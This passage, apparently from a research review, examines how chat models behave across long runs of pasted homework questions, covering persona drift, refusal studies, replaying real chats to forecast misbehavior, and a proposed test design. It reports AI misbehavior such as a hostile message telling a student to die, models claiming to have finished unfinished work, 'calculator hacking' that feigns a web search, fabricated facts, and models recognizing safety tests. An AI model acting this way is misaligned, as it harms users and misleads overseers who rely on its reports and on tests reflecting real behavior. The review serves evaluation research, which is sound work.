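None of the experiments so far explains how a homework session could end in a message telling the student to die. One theory is that a model can drift away from its role as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this drift in three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

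As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded them while each model acted as itself and while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles.

The position of a new reply along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character. To check that the axis affects behavior, the researchers pushed the activations along it. Pushing toward the assistant end made the models less likely to go along with harmful role-play, and pushing the other way made them more likely to take on a new identity.

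They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that kept them in character included technical questions and requests to do a limited task or edit a text.

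Most messages in a question run are of these kinds, which is evidence against the worry that question runs are dangerous. A reply's position on the axis also depended mostly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. The models therefore don't seem to move steadily away from their usual character whatever the user writes. A new true/false question should pull a model back toward its normal role, even after some odd messages.

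By this account, the Gemini chat should have been fairly safe, since it consisted of editing requests and quiz questions. The pasted questions about abuse were upsetting, but the student wasn't confiding in the chatbot about his own life. Gradual drift is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a sudden jump is still possible.

Lu and colleagues didn't test homework questions or Gemini. Their averages over 100 conversations can also hide a single strange reply. They measured how far models had moved from the assistant role, which is different from how often models gave harmful answers. Models that had moved further away gave harmful answers to dangerous questions more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, but the demon was more harmful.

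### Refusals after harmless questions

The other safety worry is that a model might answer a dangerous question because it has just answered many harmless ones. The few direct tests use very short conversations and don't show a large effect in that direction.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that nine commercial models were less likely to comply with a borderline request when they had first answered one harmless question. If this also happened after many questions, students might see more needless refusals. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), an internal signal linked to refusal responded to 93.0% of harmful requests sent on their own and to 89.5% sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic. This small drop doesn't show that the model answered more of the requests.

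Longer interactions don't have a consistent effect either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a single exchange with tasks that took several turns. Four of the eight models refused more often in the longer version, and the other four less often. The two versions also differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough.

Simhi and colleagues found that when similar questions came in a row, models that had just answered one question from SORRY-Bench also answered the next one 67% of the time, against 34% when the questions were shuffled. This does not clearly support the worry, because similar questions are also similarly acceptable, and the effect was much smaller when the question stayed the same. All the questions came from a collection designed to test refusals. Nobody seems to have published a test with twenty ordinary worksheet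 questions followed by a borderline one.

Models can give unsafe replies much more often to follow-up questions when the user has a risky goal. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated patients told the models that they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Every model got worse at the second turn. These patients kept asking about the same treatment and had stated their plans, whereas worksheet questions about medicines are separate from one another and have no such plan behind them.

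*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. Some of the tested models did well on single questions but gave worse answers as the child kept asking. The setup is closer to schoolwork because the child isn't trying to attack the tested model, but the scenarios were deliberately sensitive and the questions built on one another.

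The table sums up the evidence for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Evidence for accuracy loss | Evidence for safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors or refusals repeat | Weak for separate questions: errors cluster, but their total hardly changes (Simhi and colleagues) | Weak: refusals cluster, mostly because neighboring questions are alike |
| Change of topic | Clear in older models (Gupta and colleagues); newer reasoning models notice most changes (Sinha and colleagues) | Not tested |
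| Instructions in pieces | Strong, with a 39% average drop (Laban and Hayashi), but pasted questions are usually complete | Not tested |
| The model's own earlier answers | Strong when answers depend on each other (Şenol); little effect on complete requests (Huang and colleagues) | Not tested |
| More turns | Mixed: neutral turns can help (Neergaard and colleagues), while scores fall on patients' later questions (*ThReadMed-QA*) | No consistent direction (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*) |
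| Pressure to change an answer | Strong on medical questions (*Stop Listening to Me!*), but students rarely object | Indirect: a wrong medical answer can be dangerous |
| Drift out of character | Not tested | Clear drift in emotional and philosophical chats, little in coding and writing (Lu and colleagues) |
| Harmless questions before a borderline one | Not tested | None after one question, when nine models became more cautious (Jordan); long runs not tested |
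| Follow-ups toward a risky goal | Not tested | Strong (*TAF-MED*), but unlike a worksheet |

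## Safety tests built from real or simulated everyday use

AI companies could test models directly on rapid runs of copy-pasted questions, because their usage logs contain such sessions. OpenAI already tests new models on old ChatGPT conversations. It described this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations", and in 2026 Williams and colleagues described a large study of it under the name "deployment simulation".

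### Replaying old chats with a new model

The researchers pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated process searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers add any important ones to a fixed list. For each behavior on the list, a GPT-5 grader with written instructions measures how often it occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the same graders measure the same behaviors in real traffic to show how far off the forecast was.

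The researchers sample messages rather than conversations, so a chat with 40 pasted questions has 40 chances of being picked, and the sampled message usually comes with a long history. Runs of questions should therefore appear about as often as they do in ChatGPT. However, the study covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out chats with attached files, such as a student's photo of a worksheet.

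The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Harassment, which covers abusive or threatening content directed at a person, is the closest to Gemini's message to the Michigan student. No category covers needless refusals or honest mistakes, so a wrong quiz answer would count only if, for example, the model's private reasoning had identified the answer as wrong.

The graders found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, which works out to about 440 cases in the sample of roughly 700,000. Most of it was presumably abuse that users had asked for, such as an angry message to an ex. One unprovoked insult to a student would hardly change the total, so OpenAI would have to count requested and unrequested abuse separately to notice it.

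Williams and colleagues don't report rates by type of session. If 1% of the 700,000 replies came from question runs (an invented share), that would be 7,000 replies. If none of those contained an unprovoked insult, the rate for question runs would be below about 1 in 2,300 replies, with 95% confidence. OpenAI could probably calculate the actual rate from data it already has.

### How well the replays predicted behavior after release

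| Behavior of GPT-5.4 | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the replays' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult cases from real chats, did so in 7 of 13.

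The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat it in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on average.

Calculator hacking is the best example of a problem that standard tests missed. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This started with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no test for it. The team later found the behavior by running its automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so a search before release would have caught it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common.

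Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, 21 times too low. The team traced most of its large errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. This matters for pasted questions because a replay that tidied the text could remove leftovers such as the stray "Listen" in the Gemini chat.

The time of year may also matter. The forecast for March 2026 used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays, when students presumably paste in fewer worksheets. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week than between models, and they now suspect that the most recent traffic would work better. For homework, traffic from the same part of the previous school year might be a good alternative.

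### Homework can look like a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of standard tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones, so replays largely solve the problem of obviously artificial tests.

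Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. One of the cues GPT-5.2 relied on was exam-style questions, which include pasted quiz questions. A safety test made of worksheets doesn't need to hide its exam-style questions. It would be realistic if the model flagged it as a test as often as it flags real homework, but that rate is unknown.

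A model may be able to identify a test when asked without raising the possibility unprompted. In real use, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment in only 0.018% of conversations, so it seems unlikely that many students get better behavior because the model treats their conversation as a test.

### Searching for ordinary prompts that go wrong

Replays are an inefficient way to find very rare failures, because almost every reply is fine. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, instead looks for the prompts most likely to cause failures. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents partner organizations, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behavior. But if the behavior appears only once in a million replies, an agent rewarded only for producing it will learn almost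 nothing.

Transluce's answer is the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies show the behavior. A lower limit is easier to find than the exact rate. If a few known harmful replies have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, the behavior must occur at least that often. An agent can then get credit for a prompt that raises the limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, even if no harmful reply has appeared yet. In tests on versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, the agents found ordinary-sounding prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

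*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 1,300 patterns of strange behavior from six newer models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One model, Inkling, answered a question about cleaning grout and then suggested an intimate session with the user. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replied in Russian to an English prompt about a lifeboat dilemma. That prompt could easily have come from a philosophy assignment, since it laid out the scenario in bullets and asked for a discussion of ethical tensions.

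Some of these behaviors appeared in 1% of replies to their prompts, others in nearly all. Because the search selected the prompts, these rates don't measure how often the behaviors occur in everyday use. If a prompt produces a bad reply 1% of the time and one message in a million resembles it (an invented figure), such messages would account for one bad reply per 100 million messages. A company could estimate how common these messages are by searching its logs for similar prompts.

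WeirdChat covers only single prompts, so it can't show how a long conversation history affects an assistant's replies. The same kind of search could look for histories that lead to hostile replies. An agent would choose and order twenty questions from real worksheets, and its reward would rise with the probability that the assistant's next reply is hostile. Limiting the agent to real questions would keep it from drifting toward sessions no student would have.

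Goodfire, an AI research company, offers another shortcut for finding failures like Gemini's message to the student, which it cites as an example. The method compares a model's word probabilities before and after post-training and exaggerates the differences. If post-training made a hostile opening slightly more likely, the exaggerated model will produce it much more often. Only Google could have run homework sessions through such a version of Gemini, because outsiders had neither set of probabilities. Testers would still need to check whether a failure in the exaggerated model also occurs in the real one.

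### How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers without access to logs often use another model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic this is by giving 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when a person played the customer, but up to 77.8% with a simulator. The simulated customers usually gave more details up front and complained less, which made the agent's job easier.

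*Lost in Simulation* (2026) made a similar comparison. Other studies used ordinary chats. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had simulators repeat the tasks from about a thousand real conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained a better simulator on WildChat. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' real next messages in WildChat with simulated ones.

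| Measure | Real users | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| Words the user writes per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 (prompted models) | Liu and colleagues |
| Share of the request given in the first message | 56% | 70% to 77% (prompted models) | Gul and colleagues |
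| Next messages that change the topic | 6% to 10% | 0% | Huang |

A student who sends "add more" and then pastes in a question from another subject differs from the typical simulator in almost every row of the table. These differences can vary, though. *Lost in Simulation* found that its simulated and human users wrote messages of similar length, and Huang suspects that the simulators' instructions kept them from changing the topic.

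Simulated users can also object to an assistant's mistakes more often than real users do. Huang looked at cases where the assistant disagreed with something the user had said. The main simulator, a GPT model, objected to 49% of the disagreements that another model judged wrong and to 21% of those it judged right. Real users objected at nearly the same rate in both cases, 24% and 19%. These results may not carry over exactly to students who paste in questions, because they usually haven't taken a position. But a simulator that can answer the question correctly could easily object to a mistake that a real student would hand in.

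Nobody seems to have published a simulator that works through pasted quiz questions. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded conversations made of unrelated questions. *SimulatorArena* (2025) includes mathematics tutoring, but its human participants picked problems they wanted to learn to solve.

Simulators do not handle command-only turns much better. UserLM-2.0, the simulator by Gul and colleagues, trained on conversations of at most five user turns and received no reward for a conversation if it repeated an earlier message word for word, for example by sending "add more" twice. This rule prevents a common fault in simulators, but about 12% of real conversations failed the quality check that includes it. The grading instructions in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) suit question runs better because they grade the simulator on whether it gives direct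 commands as the real user did, and they penalize "over-polishing terse users".

For question runs, a simple script may be better than a simulator. The next question on a worksheet doesn't depend on the last answer, so the script can paste it in. It could also send "add more" whenever the answer to an essay question is shorter than, say, 100 words.

### Privacy, old answers, cost and missed harms

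Replaying real chats raises privacy problems. OpenAI automatically removes identifying details before a replay and publishes only totals, but it acknowledges that companies usually can't share the conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their test with 100,000 public WildChat conversations. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful for such tests, though its conversations are old and mostly short.

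Worksheets are rarely private, so an outside researcher could take questions from open textbooks and would need only a few aggregate figures from a company, such as the usual length of a run and how often students send "add more". Clio could probably supply these without anyone reading a chat.

Old logs also contain an older model's answers, so in a replay of the fortieth question, the new model sees 39 answers it didn't write. Williams and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The results differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, much less than the errors caused by the replay software. But this is an average over all kinds of chat, and a model that gets worse because of its own earlier mistakes might not get worse after another model's good answers.

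For question runs, an easy solution is to have the new model answer every question from the start, because most of the student's messages still make sense whatever it writes. This wouldn't work in a negotiation or an argument. It would also fail for a student who pastes the assistant's last answer back for editing, as the Gemini student did, unless the script inserted the new model's answer instead.

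Regenerating every answer costs more than replaying the last one, but the difference is small for a company. With 60 tokens per question and 300 per reply, a run of 20 questions needs 69,600 tokens of input and 6,000 of output. At invented prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, 15,000 runs would cost about $1,500. Grading all 300,000 replies with a strong model could cost more than generating them. OpenAI has a tool for this problem called LASER, which it says uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the conversations most worth grading.

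The graders may be the weakest part of these tests. *WeirdChat* describes an early grader for self-harm that counted putting ice on skin as a harmful recommendation. People reviewed transcripts and corrected such errors over several rounds, until the grader's judgments consistently matched their own. In a test of 300,000 replies, a grader that wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000 would produce 300 false alarms, few enough for one person to read in a few days.

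Missed harms are harder to notice. Williams and colleagues assume that their search would catch any new kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, so it could miss one that appears only once. A tester can measure how often a grader misses bad replies by hiding known examples among the real ones. If the grader finds 80 of 100 hidden insults, then finding none in *n* real replies gives an upper limit on the rate of insults of about 3/(0.8*n*) instead of 3/*n*.

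When users react to an assistant's replies, their reactions can help graders. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. A student who silently pastes in the next question gives no such signal, so graders have to judge the replies alone. They should also read the whole session, because some problems are only visible across several replies. In one of Sheahan's examples, an assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same needless offer, which would look harmless in any single reply.

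### A test for question runs

A useful test would compare the same questions in one long chat and in separate chats. It should include four types of session in equal numbers:

- questions from one worksheet
- questions from several subjects
- worksheets on sensitive subjects, such as abuse or poisons
- runs with frequent commands such as "add more"

If a company knows how common each type is, it can estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the results:

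overall rate = Σ (share of type in real use × failure rate of type).

In the main version, the model answers all 20 questions in one chat and sees its own earlier answers. In the control group, each question goes into a new chat, except "Add more", which stays with the question and answer it refers to because it would mean nothing on its own.

Half the runs keep the worksheet's question order, which is realistic. The other half use a random order, so a hard question is as likely to come second as nineteenth. The question about household cleaners, or a similar borderline one, should appear at the beginning of some runs and at the end of others.

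**Leftover text.** Each run exists once with the question numbers, point values and stray button labels, and once without them. Together with the two chat formats, this makes four versions. With invented results, they might look like this:

| Format | Leftover text | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One chat | Kept | 4% |
| One chat | Removed | 3% |
| Separate chats | Kept | 3% |
| Separate chats | Removed | 3% |

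Here the clutter would cause extra mistakes only in a long chat. If both one-chat versions had 4% wrong answers, the long chat itself would be the problem. A follow-up could then replace the earlier questions with an equally long conversation about a single task, to test whether the mistakes came from the amount of text or the number of separate questions.

Testers can score multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Graders who don't know which version they are reading check for needless refusals, insults, dangerous advice and answers to the wrong question. After a failure, testers continue the run to the end to see whether the model recovers. If they can see the model's word probabilities, they can also use the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues.

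**Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

replies. For 3% and 4%, that is roughly 5,300. Replies in the same run aren't independent, and the correction used earlier (a factor of 2.9) raises the number to about 15,400, or 770 runs of 20 questions. At the invented prices above, all four versions together would cost around $200 before grading, which a university group could afford.

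Detecting rare harms takes the 15,000 runs calculated earlier, and even those might not show whether long chats are riskier. Suppose three hostile replies appear in the long chats and none in the control group. If both formats were equally risky, all three would still occur in the long chats one time in eight. It would take less compute to take each run that ended badly and resend its last question thousands of times, with and without the earlier messages.
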